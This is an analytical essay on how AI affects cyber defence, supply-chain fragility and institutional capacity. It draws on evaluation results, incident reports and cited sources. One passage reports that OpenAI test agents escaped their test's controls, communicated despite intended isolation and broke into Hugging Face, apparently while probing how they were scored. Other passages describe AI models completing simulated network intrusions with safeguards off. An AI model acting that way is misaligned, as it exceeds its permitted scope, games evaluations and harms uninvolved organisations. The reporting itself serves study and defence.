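An invented example shows what happens if AI speeds up finding flaws more than installing repairs. Suppose a hospital's suppliers release ten repairs a month and its staff take 40 days to install each one. The flaws that each month's repairs fix then add up to 400 flaw-days, where a flaw-day is one known flaw left open for one day.

| Situation | Repairs released a month | Days to install each | Flaw-days from each month's repairs |
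|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| Discovery ten times as fast, installation twice as fast | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Both ten times as fast | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Discovery ten times as fast, installation within a day | 100 | 1 | 100 |

If discovery rises tenfold and installation takes half as long, exposure rises fivefold, from about 13 open flaws on an average day to about 67. The hospital would have to install repairs ten times as fast to keep exposure at its original level. According to Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI*, the Swiss agency recommends installing critical updates within 24 hours on systems reachable over the internet. A hospital that did this for every repair would be safer than it was before AI.

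Supporters of acceleration can reply that the flaws will run out. Suppose the hospital's software contains 1,200 flaws and nobody adds new ones. At the old pace, defenders take ten years to find them all, and the hospital accumulates 48,000 flaw-days. At the new pace, defenders take one year, and the hospital accumulates 24,000. Faster discovery also leaves attackers less time to find a flaw that no defender knows about. The total danger therefore falls, but the hospital faces half the old exposure in a tenth of the time, which may be more than its staff can handle.

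Suppliers often put many repairs into one update, so a hundred repairs don't necessarily take ten times as much work as ten. But AI lets programmers write new code much faster, so the number of flaws may not fall.

### How quickly attack capability has grown

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures cyber skill much as METR measures skill at software tasks, but it uses self-contained security exercises and requires an 80% success rate instead of 50%. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted.

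The exact pace is uncertain. Only six of the exercises take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could not find its limit. But the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5 months if any one of the earlier models is left out, and METR's data on software tasks imply 4.2 months.

AISI also builds simulated company networks, which require a model to plan and carry out a long attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of these attacks, The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

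| Simulated network | Defences | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Almost none | Later version of Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Almost none | Later version of Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger, with no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

The hardest network, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models took control of the protected part of the network without human help. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra needed about 43 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra about 15.

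The models had several advantages that a real attacker might lack. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and no security team was watching for intruders. One of the standard Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the machines had none of the updates released since September. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended.

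In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, did not take the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A town council with no security team also resembles the test more closely than a bank does.

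### What happened outside the simulations

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability got past the test's controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack, and METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. Daily Maverick warns against drawing broad conclusions from the incident because the test was unusual and OpenAI had reduced the safeguards.

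The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in an August statement that detecting such incidents afterwards would not be enough. Nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target. An agent may attack any system that helps it finish a task, so a small organisation may not be protected by being of little interest to hackers.

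In the autumn, people deliberately used AI agents to attack organisations. On 24 November the Swiss NCSC announced its first confirmed cases, all successful attacks on companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Two days later the agency had counted five attacks, four of them successful, according to CNA's *AI agents used in five cyber attacks in Switzerland, government says*. Three of the targets ran critical infrastructure. Attackers got into two of those, but the agency's director reported no major outages, according to Moneycab's *Erste Cyberangriffe auf kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur mit KI-Agenten*.

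Four successes in five attempts is a poor guide to how often attacks succeed in general, because five cases are very few and organisations notice and report break-ins more readily than failed attempts.

Also on 24 November, the British NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers breached some systems and made some services unavailable (Folha de Pernambuco, *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*). Italy's response team described agents that got into many systems within hours. The European Commission confirmed a breach of its personnel, medical and translation systems (*ИИ-агенты взломали критическую инфраструктуру Швейцарии*, 2026, in Russian).

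The British attackers mostly used leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems, and did not need new flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. (ARTEX is a security-testing program that attackers have adopted.) The Swiss attackers also used known software flaws. Faster repairs from software companies would therefore not have helped many of the victims, who needed somebody to change a password or take a system off the internet.

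Slower frontier progress that autumn would not have prevented these attacks either. According to Martin, the attackers often used cheap open models, which they could already download, or bought access to other models from illegal resellers. A slowdown could still delay when such models match the ones that solved Zero Energy.

These reports do not yet show how much total harm has grown. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The rise in AI-assisted attacks began just after that year ended, so it should appear in the next figures.

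### What defenders have gained

AI companies try to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak offer selected defenders cyber capabilities that the companies restrict for everyone else.

The benefit depends on how many organisations install the resulting repairs. In the simple model of attackers and defenders used earlier, a head start cuts the share of flaws open to attack from 25% to 5% if everyone installs the repairs. If only 60% do, it cuts the share from 35% to 23%, a drop of 12 percentage points instead of 20.

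Defenders could also use AI to attack their own networks. At $168 a run, a town council could test its network every month for about $2,000 a year, if it had access to a model without the usual cyber safeguards and its network were as small as AISI's. It would then need somebody to fix what the model found. When the British government announced Cyber Shield, a national system of automated defence, Kevin Marriott of the security company Immersive asked whether anyone would act on the findings or whether they would "simply disappear into the abyss", according to Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*.

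The British government has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre whose main job will be to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Cyber Shield should also repair flaws. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames much of the danger on organisations that have spent too little on technology for decades.

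Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks organisational constraints hold back automated defence more than technical ones do. Attackers can let an agent try anything because they lose nothing if a hospital's computers crash, but the hospital has to show beforehand that an automatic change will not interrupt its work. Chismon called it "an inconvenient truth" that attacks could grow while automated defence struggles to keep up, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*.

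He suggests that organisations begin by automating the least risky actions, such as advising staff. More research could extend the range of actions they can automate. For example, if an AI could prove exactly which connections a hospital system needs to make, the hospital could block all the others without fear of breaking the system. Better AI could bring this protective work forward, which favours acceleration, but only once hospitals trust the proof.

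### The long run and the transition period

Barak, who doubted that a pause would lead to much useful adaptation, expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he gives three causes of weak computer security. Companies earn more from new features than from fixing flaws, and other people often bear the losses from an attack. Institutions such as hospitals and city halls cannot afford full-time staff to install updates and check settings. People also fall for tricks, such as a web address with one letter changed.

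He thinks AI can weaken all of these causes. If writing code costs almost nothing, a company no longer has to choose between new features and repairs. AI could also make formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, practical for complex software. His example of a nearly flawless program is TeX, which typesets scientific papers. Donald Knuth, who wrote it, stopped adding features in 1990 and has only corrected mistakes since.

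Barak imagines small institutions using AI agents to install updates and watch for intruders day and night. These agents can be tricked too, but they fail in different ways from people, so he expects the two together to be harder to fool than either alone. He also argues that if intelligence grows with computing power, defenders should usually win as long as they have much more computing power than criminals and use it well.

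Barak accepts that attackers may adopt AI earlier than defenders and that AI may allow new kinds of attack in the short run. He therefore wants companies and governments to help defenders move faster, especially small institutions, and considers this at least as important as blocking attackers. The short run he describes is the transition period, when a hospital could lose its patient records even if he is right about the long run.

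How long the short run lasts depends largely on how soon these institutions get the AI staff he describes. An agent that installed every repair within a day would move the hospital in the example to the last row of the table. But the hospital would have to trust the agent not to restart the wrong machine during an operation, and Chismon says this kind of assurance needs more research. Somebody would also have to accept responsibility for the agent's mistakes.

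Old equipment will take longer to secure, because no AI agent can install an update that the manufacturer never wrote. Haigh advises organisations to take offline any system that they cannot scan, update or monitor effectively, but a hospital that depends on an old medical scanner would first have to pay for a new one. The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Faster AI progress does little to shorten this exposure, because organisations need money to replace the equipment.

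### Figures that would settle the question

The most useful figure would be the number of days between the release of a repair and its installation, measured separately for hospitals, local governments and users of volunteer-run software. The Swiss agency's recommended 24 hours and Haigh's advice to deal with flaws "within hours, not days" are only targets. An average would hide the organisations in most danger. If attacks begin three days after a release, and half of all hospitals install the repair within two days, the typical hospital is safe, but the slowest tenth might take three months and be exposed for nearly all of that time.

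Early-access programmes could publish how many flaws they have found and how many of those now have an installed repair. A programme that found 10,000 flaws and led to 500 repairs would have created a long list of unrepaired flaws that somebody could steal. Maintainers could report how long confirmed flaws go unrepaired, which would show whether AI is reducing volunteers' workload or giving them more than they can handle.

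Cybersecurity agencies could record how long a fix had been available for the flaw used in each break-in. If most victims could have installed the fix months earlier, money should go to installing fixes and to basic measures such as better passwords. If attackers increasingly use flaws that nobody else knew about, giving defenders early access to the strongest models becomes more valuable, and so does delaying the release of those models. Agencies would also need to count failed attacks, perhaps by monitoring a fixed sample of organisations, to learn whether the success rate is rising.

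AISI plans to add active defences to its simulated networks. If a security team, human or AI, can usually stop the strongest models there, quick detection may make up for slow repair. Small institutions would then need access to such a team more urgently than faster updates.

Multiplying the number of known flaws by the days they stay open would give a real measure of exposure in place of the invented table. If exposure and the rate of successful break-ins fell for small hospitals as well as large banks while attackers' models kept improving, the long run Barak describes would have begun. If both fell for banks but kept rising for hospitals, faster progress would be protecting the organisations that can put its benefits to use and leaving the others more exposed.

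## Whether supply chains become sturdier or more brittle

A hospital with well-protected computers can still run short of supplies if one of its suppliers is attacked. In August 2026, a cyber incident disrupted order processing and shipping at Boston Scientific, a medical device maker, according to DysruptionHub's *Boston Scientific cyber incident disrupts global operations* (2026). AI could make such failures rarer by helping firms predict shortages, or more common by making more firms depend on the same few systems.

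### How one failure stops many firms

Stock keeps a failure at one firm from reaching the next. If a wholesaler stops deliveries for a week, a pharmacy with ten days' supply of a medicine can keep dispensing it, while one with three days' supply has none for four days.

The number of suppliers also matters. Suppose a factory needs ten parts, each from a different supplier that delivers on 99% of days. If the suppliers fail independently, the factory gets all ten parts on about 90% of days (0.99¹⁰). A second supplier for each part raises this to 99.9%. But if all twenty suppliers take orders through one system that works on 99% of days, it falls to about 98.9%.

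| Arrangement | Days when all ten parts arrive | Days when nothing arrives |
|---|---|---|
| One independent supplier for each part | 90.4% | Practically none |
| Two independent suppliers for each part | 99.9% | Practically none |
| Two suppliers for each part, all using one ordering system | 98.9% | 1% |

The shared system cancels most of the benefit of the second suppliers, and on three or four days a year it stops all twenty suppliers at once. For a car factory, missing ten parts may be no worse than missing one, because it can't finish a car either way. But a pharmacy can usually cope without one medicine in ten, and can't cope without all of them.

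Firms often don't know when their suppliers depend on the same source. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* cites later research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms, which found that 12 to 13% of their direct suppliers depended on the same supplier one step further back.

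Buyers can make a shortage worse by reacting to it. If a supplier can meet 95% of its customers' needs and they all order double to be safe, it can fill less than half of the orders. Failures can also spread back to suppliers, because a factory that stops production stops paying for parts.

### The fragile-world hypothesis

Manheim argues that a society could collapse even if it never invents the kind of technology Bostrom warns about, one that destroys the civilization that invents it by default. His reasons are that useful inventions come to depend on each other and that firms keep removing spare parts and spare time to save money. He proposes that if technology develops indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

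His basic model is the general form of the ten-supplier example. If a system needs all *N* of its parts, and part *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, the system fails with probability:

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂) … (1 − *F*_N)

Each additional part raises this probability. Farms used to need a blacksmith and some draught animals, and a farmer in trouble could borrow from a neighbour, who was probably not in trouble at the same time. Modern farms need satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and a server failure can affect all the farms in a district at once.

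Firms spend too little on backups because much of the benefit goes to others, which is also why a county may not pay alone to trace fake recordings. If a breakdown would cost a wholesaler £10 million and its customers £40 million, the wholesaler will weigh the price of a backup against only its own £10 million, a fifth of the total loss.

Manheim thinks moderate precautions could even add to the danger, because when breakdowns are rarer, firms build further on a weak system before anything exposes the weakness. By then the firms have scrapped the old equipment, and the people who could run it have left.

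If a serious flaw in a new system takes five years to find, a company that replaces its systems every ten years can probably still go back to the old way of working, but one that replaces them every two years will have built two more generations on top of the flaw. Faster progress would therefore make economies more fragile, unless AI also shortened the time it takes to find flaws.

Manheim names several assumptions that his hypothesis depends on. One is that weaknesses stay hard to find. An AI system that read contracts and shipping records might have discovered the pigment factory before the tsunami, and the carmakers could then have paid for a backup for that one factory. Another is that new technology keeps favouring efficiency over robustness in at least one critical field, such as farming or transport. Some technology improves both, as when a program runs on many computers and continues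 if one breaks.

The internet seems to be a counterexample, since it is very complex and rarely fails as a whole. Manheim replies that engineers designed it to survive faults, but that such designs protect mainly against the faults engineers expect. Competition might also provide resilience, because customers can switch to another firm when one fails. Manheim responds that many markets are consolidating, and that large, diversified banks still spread risk to each other in 2007.

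The formula also leaves out improvisation. A factory can redesign a product, borrow parts or pay more for a substitute, so losing one supplier rarely stops it for good. The claim that collapse is inevitable is very hard to test, because a long period without disaster fits both a sturdy economy and one that is becoming more fragile. The argument about the wholesaler is stronger because it relies only on the common observation that firms don't pay for losses that fall on others.

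### What stoppages have cost

The best-known example of such losses is NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military hackers released in June 2017 through updates to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies with offices in Ukraine, including the shipping firm Maersk, which carried nearly a fifth of the world's container trade. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) describes how Maersk lost every online copy of the directory that controlled access to its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the office there. Staff took bookings by WhatsApp while Maersk rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. The White House put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

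A cyber attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped the carmaker's production for five weeks from 1 September 2025 and affected about 5,000 businesses, according to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025). The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit, estimated the cost at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion (Wells, 2025). Jaguar Land Rover will bear more than half of that, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* (2025). The rest averages less than £190,000 per affected business, a loss that might put a small supplier out of business, though a large one could absorb it.

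On 11 and 12 October 2026, attackers raised the temperature in refrigerators at Intermarché, Carrefour, Monoprix and other competing supermarket chains across France, in some places to 50°C. Mathur (2026), in *From supermarkets to airports*, reports that the attackers apparently exploited weaknesses in controllers from one Danish manufacturer, Danfoss. A shopper who found empty shelves at one supermarket might therefore have found them at its rival too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 10 Cyber-Attacks of 2026* (2026) adds that France blamed Iranian groups, and that a second wave in November reached at least nine other European countries.

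| Stoppage | What stopped | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Shipping, drug production and other business in many countries | About $10 billion |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Car production for five weeks | £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion |
| French supermarkets, October 2026 | Refrigeration at about 700 sites | Tens of millions of euros in one day |
| Ahold Delhaize, October 2026 | Systems at supermarkets in the Netherlands and the United States | €200 million to €250 million in lost sales |

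The supermarket figure is one chief executive's estimate of the whole industry's losses. Ahold Delhaize told investors it expected its own operating income to fall by only €75 million to €100 million (Cybernews, *Ahold Delhaize cyberattack may cost up to €250M*, 2026). The company contained most of the disruption within two weeks.

Attackers may also be trying to stop production more often. *Attacks on US firms have moved from stealing data to stopping production* (Stanciuc, 2026) draws this conclusion from a Reuters tally. In July, for example, a ransomware attack halted production lines at Fairlife, Coca-Cola's dairy business (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Coca-Cola shuts down Fairlife dairy production lines following ransomware attack*). There appears to be no public evidence that AI carried out any of the attacks in the table. But the attacks show how much a stoppage can cost, and if AI agents break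 into more networks, they would presumably cause more stoppages.

### Many customers of one provider

Software that usually makes companies safer can also stop their work by accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion.

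Supply chains that use AI depend on a new set of shared providers. Many firms use models from a handful of developers, and those models run in the data centres of a few cloud companies. If one model fails, a warehouse can switch to another only if it has already tested the second model with its own software and the two run in different data centres.

Shared mistakes are harder to notice than an outage and may go undetected for weeks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A firm that uses a second model to check the first therefore gets less protection than it would from an independent check.

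AI agents can also cause shortages when each one makes a sensible decision. Suppose a hundred pharmacies use agents to order medicine, and the agents all learn that a factory has closed. Each agent orders a month's extra stock from the only other manufacturer. If that manufacturer can fill only twenty of these orders, eighty pharmacies get nothing extra, and the first twenty hold stock that patients elsewhere need sooner. People stockpile too, but more slowly, which gives the manufacturer time to ration its supply. Jackson also cites how fast agents can act as a reason to expect accidents.

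### Memory chips and electricity

Demand from AI has already strained the supply chain for memory chips. AI data centres need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking ordinary memory chips so that processors can read data faster. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron control 95% of the world's memory supply and have moved production towards the more profitable stacked kind. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* cites estimates that data centres will consume 50 to 70% of all memory chips made in 2026.

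The prices of some chips have risen tenfold in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. W5 Technologies, a small American company that makes military communications equipment, had ordered servers months ahead to meet a deadline. Days after promising that the servers were on their way, the supplier diverted them to a "more important order." W5 found replacements at three smaller manufacturers, paid an extra $2,000 and ran more tests. It met its deadline by improvising, but a firm without those contacts might have missed it.

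Carmakers depend on older types of memory. S&P Global (2026) found that prices for one common type had risen by about 70% in the year to January. In December, Jeremie Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S (2025) had expected higher memory costs to cut carmakers' profits but not their output, since carmakers had coped with larger cost increases from US tariffs. They warned, however, that panic buying might interrupt some production. Huang (2026) reported in *AI demand-driven memory crunch leaves smart cars exposed* that by July, smart cars were among the products hit hardest, and Chinese carmakers faced sharper shortages than others.

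The effect on phones is easier to count. Five large manufacturers have reportedly cut their combined shipment plans for 2027 from 775 million phones to 670 million, or by about 14%, according to Mondo's *Samsung, Xiaomi i Apple smanjuju planove proizvodnje* (2026). Most people can keep an old phone for another year, but shortages of medical devices or telephone network equipment would be more serious. Nine US trade associations warned of both in NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026). They were lobbying for help, and their letter gives no figure for lost medical device production.

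More factories would end the shortage, but a new one takes at least two years to build. Memory makers have been through several gluts, and one executive told Reuters that they fear a new factory would stand idle if demand for AI fell (Cyprus Mail, *The AI frenzy is driving a memory chip supply crisis*, 2025). CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* reports that some buyers from Shenzhen to California have begun hoarding chips.

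Accounts differ on how much of SK Hynix's memory supply is still unsold. Hindustan Times reports that the company has sold out of its main memory products through 2029. According to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026), long-term agreements cover more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. If the second account is right, smaller buyers may still be able to bid for the rest. Either way, the company expects demand to exceed supply until 2030.

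Faster AI progress makes this shortage worse if it brings more spending on data centres, because new memory factories take just as long to build. A slowdown would free some chips for carmakers and hospitals, but it could also lead memory makers to cancel the factories that would end the shortage, especially if nobody knew how long the slowdown would last.

Data centres are also adding to a shortage of large power transformers. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use nearly 3% by 2030. It found that buyers waited up to four years for large transformers, almost twice as long as in 2021. Part of the demand comes from countries replacing old grids and connecting wind and solar farms. But towns may now have to compete for transformers with data centres, which can usually pay more.

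Data centres can also disturb the grid because they respond to faults in similar ways. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a power line in Virginia led about 60 of them to switch to backup power within moments, according to accounts of an investigation by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Each data centre protected itself correctly, but together they cut demand by about 1,500 megawatts, and operators had to reduce generation quickly to keep the grid stable.

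### Taiwan and export controls

By common estimates, factories in Taiwan make about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. A Chinese blockade or invasion could stop exports, and no other country could replace those chips within a year or two. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that the United States make more advanced AI chips at home for this reason. Domestic factories would take years to build and would probably cost more to run. They would still need chemicals and machines from abroad.

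Governments can disrupt a supply chain without a war. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant. The chips were simple and cheap, but Honda had to stop a car factory in Mexico when it ran short of them. Exports resumed after talks between the United States and China. With a better forecast, Honda might have stocked more chips, but only governments could lift the ban.

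AI progress affects the risk to chip supply chains mainly through politics. As advanced chips become more important to military and economic power, governments have more reason to restrict them and rivals have more reason to retaliate. An AI that designed better chips would not change this unless other countries could manufacture those chips.

### What AI has done for planners

The best-tested benefit is more accurate forecasting. In the M5 competition of 2020, 5,507 teams tried to predict sales of Walmart products. The winning team used machine learning, and its forecasts were 22% more accurate than those of the best standard method in the comparison. But only 7.5% of the teams beat that method, so a firm that buys forecasting software can't assume it will get the winner's results.

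Weather forecasts have improved too. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its physical one in February 2025, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, including the paths of tropical cyclones. With earlier warning of a storm, a shipping company can send a vessel to another port.

Evidence on rerouting is weaker, because much of it comes from companies that sell or use the software. The delivery company UPS says its route-planning system saves about 100 million miles of driving a year. That figure measures efficiency on ordinary days, not how quickly UPS would recover if a flood closed its main sorting centre.

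Claims about new materials need the most checking. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California that used AI to plan its experiments, reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the results and concluded that none of the compounds was a new material. AI systems have improved a great deal since then and may yet find a replacement for a scarce metal, but a manufacturer would still have to show that the replacement works for years in a hot engine or inside a patient.

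This testing also slows much simpler substitutions. According to CSIS, carmakers can't quickly change memory suppliers, partly because they need time to qualify new parts. NCTA and the other trade associations asked the government to speed up approval when a shortage forces a company to redesign a regulated product. AI could suggest a compatible chip in an afternoon and draft the paperwork, but somebody has to run the tests and accept the risk of a mistake.

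Whether a better forecast makes a firm sturdier depends on how the firm uses it. Suppose a pharmacy holds ten days of stock, five to cover expected sales and five as a reserve in case its forecast is wrong. AI halves the forecast error, so the pharmacy cuts the reserve to two and a half days. In an ordinary month it runs out no more often than before, and it saves money. Then the wholesaler stops delivering for nine days. The pharmacy runs out after seven and a half days, when its old stock would have lasted the whole nine.

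If the pharmacy had kept all ten days of stock, AI would have made it safer without requiring any more stock. That choice is difficult because a competitor with less money tied up in stock can charge lower prices.

### What somebody has to pay for

Better planning can fix failures caused by missing information. A firm can use AI to discover that two of its suppliers share a factory, order before a storm, or learn which of its products could use another chip. The firm can do this without anyone else's agreement, and it gets most of the benefit.

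A memory factory kept half idle in normal years would have the spare capacity to end the next shortage quickly, but its owner would lose money until then. Governments could pay for the idle half, or large buyers could share the cost. Some buyers already prepay 25 to 30% of their purchases or help finance new factories, according to Hindustan Times. Such contracts encourage construction, but they also reserve much of the new supply for the firms that can afford them.

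The trade associations want the government to ensure that memory makers serve all parts of the market. With a fixed number of chips, more for car and medical device makers means fewer for data centres. The memory makers argue that intervention could distort the market and make the shortage worse. They have a point, because a cap on prices would weaken the incentive to build. But they also profit from the shortage. SK Hynix's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was more than seven times its level a year earlier.

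Another choice is whether to give Apple the permission it wants to use Chinese memory in some products. This could bring relief sooner than new factories would, but the Pentagon lists China's two main memory makers as linked to the Chinese military. Better information about the security risk and the savings would help, but nobody can decide by calculation alone how much risk to accept for cheaper memory. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "tame" technical problems, which have clear tests of success, from "wicked" ones, which keep changing as people try to solve them. They classify designing a military drone as tame and securing its supply chain as wicked.

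Governments need competition rules to address dependence on a few AI and cloud providers. They could require providers to let customers move their data and software elsewhere at little cost, though this would weaken the providers' hold on customers. They could also forbid hospitals and their main suppliers from all relying on one data centre, but this would raise the hospitals' bills every year for a benefit they might never see.

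If nobody pays for protection before an attack, the public may have to cover some of the losses. The British government agreed to guarantee most of a £1.5 billion loan to Jaguar Land Rover after the attack (teiss, 2025). The guarantee helped protect jobs at the carmaker and its suppliers, but it may also lead other large companies to expect similar help, which would give them less reason to buy their own protection.

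### A stress test for AI dependence

There is little evidence that AI itself has broken a supply chain. Jackson lists agents that wiped companies' code and AI tools that disrupted online services, but these were small incidents. The memory shortage is mostly due to AI, but so far it has raised prices and delayed orders more than it has stopped essential goods. The larger fears, such as a planning model failing for a whole industry at once, are based on comparisons with the NotPetya attack and the CrowdStrike outage.

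A stress test could replace some of these comparisons with measurements. Bank regulators already ask whether each bank would survive the same hypothetical recession. A health ministry could ask hospitals, medicine wholesalers and haulage companies to work out how they would operate for a week without their main AI provider. Part of the test should be a live trial, because a company may wrongly believe it can take orders by hand. For example, one warehouse could switch off its planning system on a quiet day and count how many orders its staff complete.

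The ministry would also need to test for failures that are hard to notice. Testers could feed slightly wrong sales figures to a copy of the planning system, then record how many days passed before anyone noticed and how much medicine the system would have sent to the wrong places by then. A third test could simulate the loss of one chip supplier, or of all those in Taiwan, to find out which medical devices would run out first.

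Every participant should report its days of stock, its backup suppliers and the cloud companies that all of them use. Firms would want to keep this secret from competitors and attackers, so the ministry might publish only the totals. Even a simple total could help the ministry decide what to fund first, for example if it showed that 70% of a country's medicine passed through wholesalers that relied on one data centre.

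The most useful comparison would be between similar firms that adopted AI planning early and late. If the early adopters kept their stock and recovered faster, AI would be making supply chains sturdier, and quicker adoption would be worth encouraging. If they cut their stock and lost the staff who knew the manual process, they would do better on ordinary days and worse in a crisis. The ministry could then require minimum stocks and regular practice without the AI system before more firms did the same.

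## Whether institutions can keep pace

To run a stress test on medicine suppliers and act on the results, a health ministry needs staff, the authority to demand honest answers, and enough public trust. Institutional erosion is a lasting loss of capacity, accountability or trust. An institution has capacity if it does its work accurately and on time, accountability if somebody has to explain each decision and can correct it, and trust if people bring their disputes to it and accept the outcome even when they lose.

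Machine-written documents are so easy to produce that they can use up an institution's capacity. Institutions become less accountable when officials let software make decisions that nobody then answers for, and persuasion, fraud and job losses can all reduce trust. Strained capacity can also weaken accountability, because overworked officials have more reason to accept whatever the software recommends.

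### More documents than people can read

In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large public funder of medical research, reported that one scientist had submitted more than 40 grant applications in a single round. AI appeared to have written most of them, at least in part. The NIH responded by limiting each lead scientist to six applications a year.

Courts cannot limit the public in this way. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court cases in which somebody filed material that an AI had invented, usually citations of cases that don't exist. In early 2025 he was finding about two a week, and by the autumn two or three a day. In one English claim for £89 million, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. These counts cover only the errors that somebody noticed. They are little help in estimating how many extra filings AI has produced, because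 nobody counts the AI-assisted filings without mistakes.

Science has a similar problem. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received 21,575 papers in 2025, up from 15,671 the year before, though part of that growth came from the field's popularity. Some reviewers also use AI. The detection company Pangram Labs estimated that AI had written about a fifth of the reviews for the 2026 meeting of another conference, ICLR.

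A small increase in work can cause a long delay if an institution is already close to its limit. Suppose a tribunal can decide 1,000 cases a month and receives 950.

| Situation | Cases received a month | Cases the tribunal can decide | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 950 | 1,000 | None |
| A fifth more filings | 1,140 | 1,000 | 1,680 |
| A fifth more filings, each taking 10% longer to check | 1,140 | 909 | About 2,770 |

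In the last row, a new case waits about three months before anyone looks at it. If the staff then get an AI tool that lets them decide 30% more cases, or 1,182 a month, they can keep up with new cases, but clearing the backlog would take more than five years. If they had had the tool from the start, no backlog would have formed.

### Decisions that nobody answers for

The best-known case of a decision without accountability predates ChatGPT. Dutch authorities used software to look for fraud among parents who received childcare benefits, and falsely accused about 30,000 of them. Parents struggled to find out why or to get anyone to correct the mistake. The scandal led the government to resign in January 2021. The software was only part of the cause, because officials had also applied harsh rules of their own.

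In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that AI damages institutions even when people use it as intended. They define an institution as the shared norms of a field such as law or medicine, which courts and hospitals put into practice. They think institutions last because people pass on expertise, can challenge decisions and believe in a common purpose, and that AI weakens all three.

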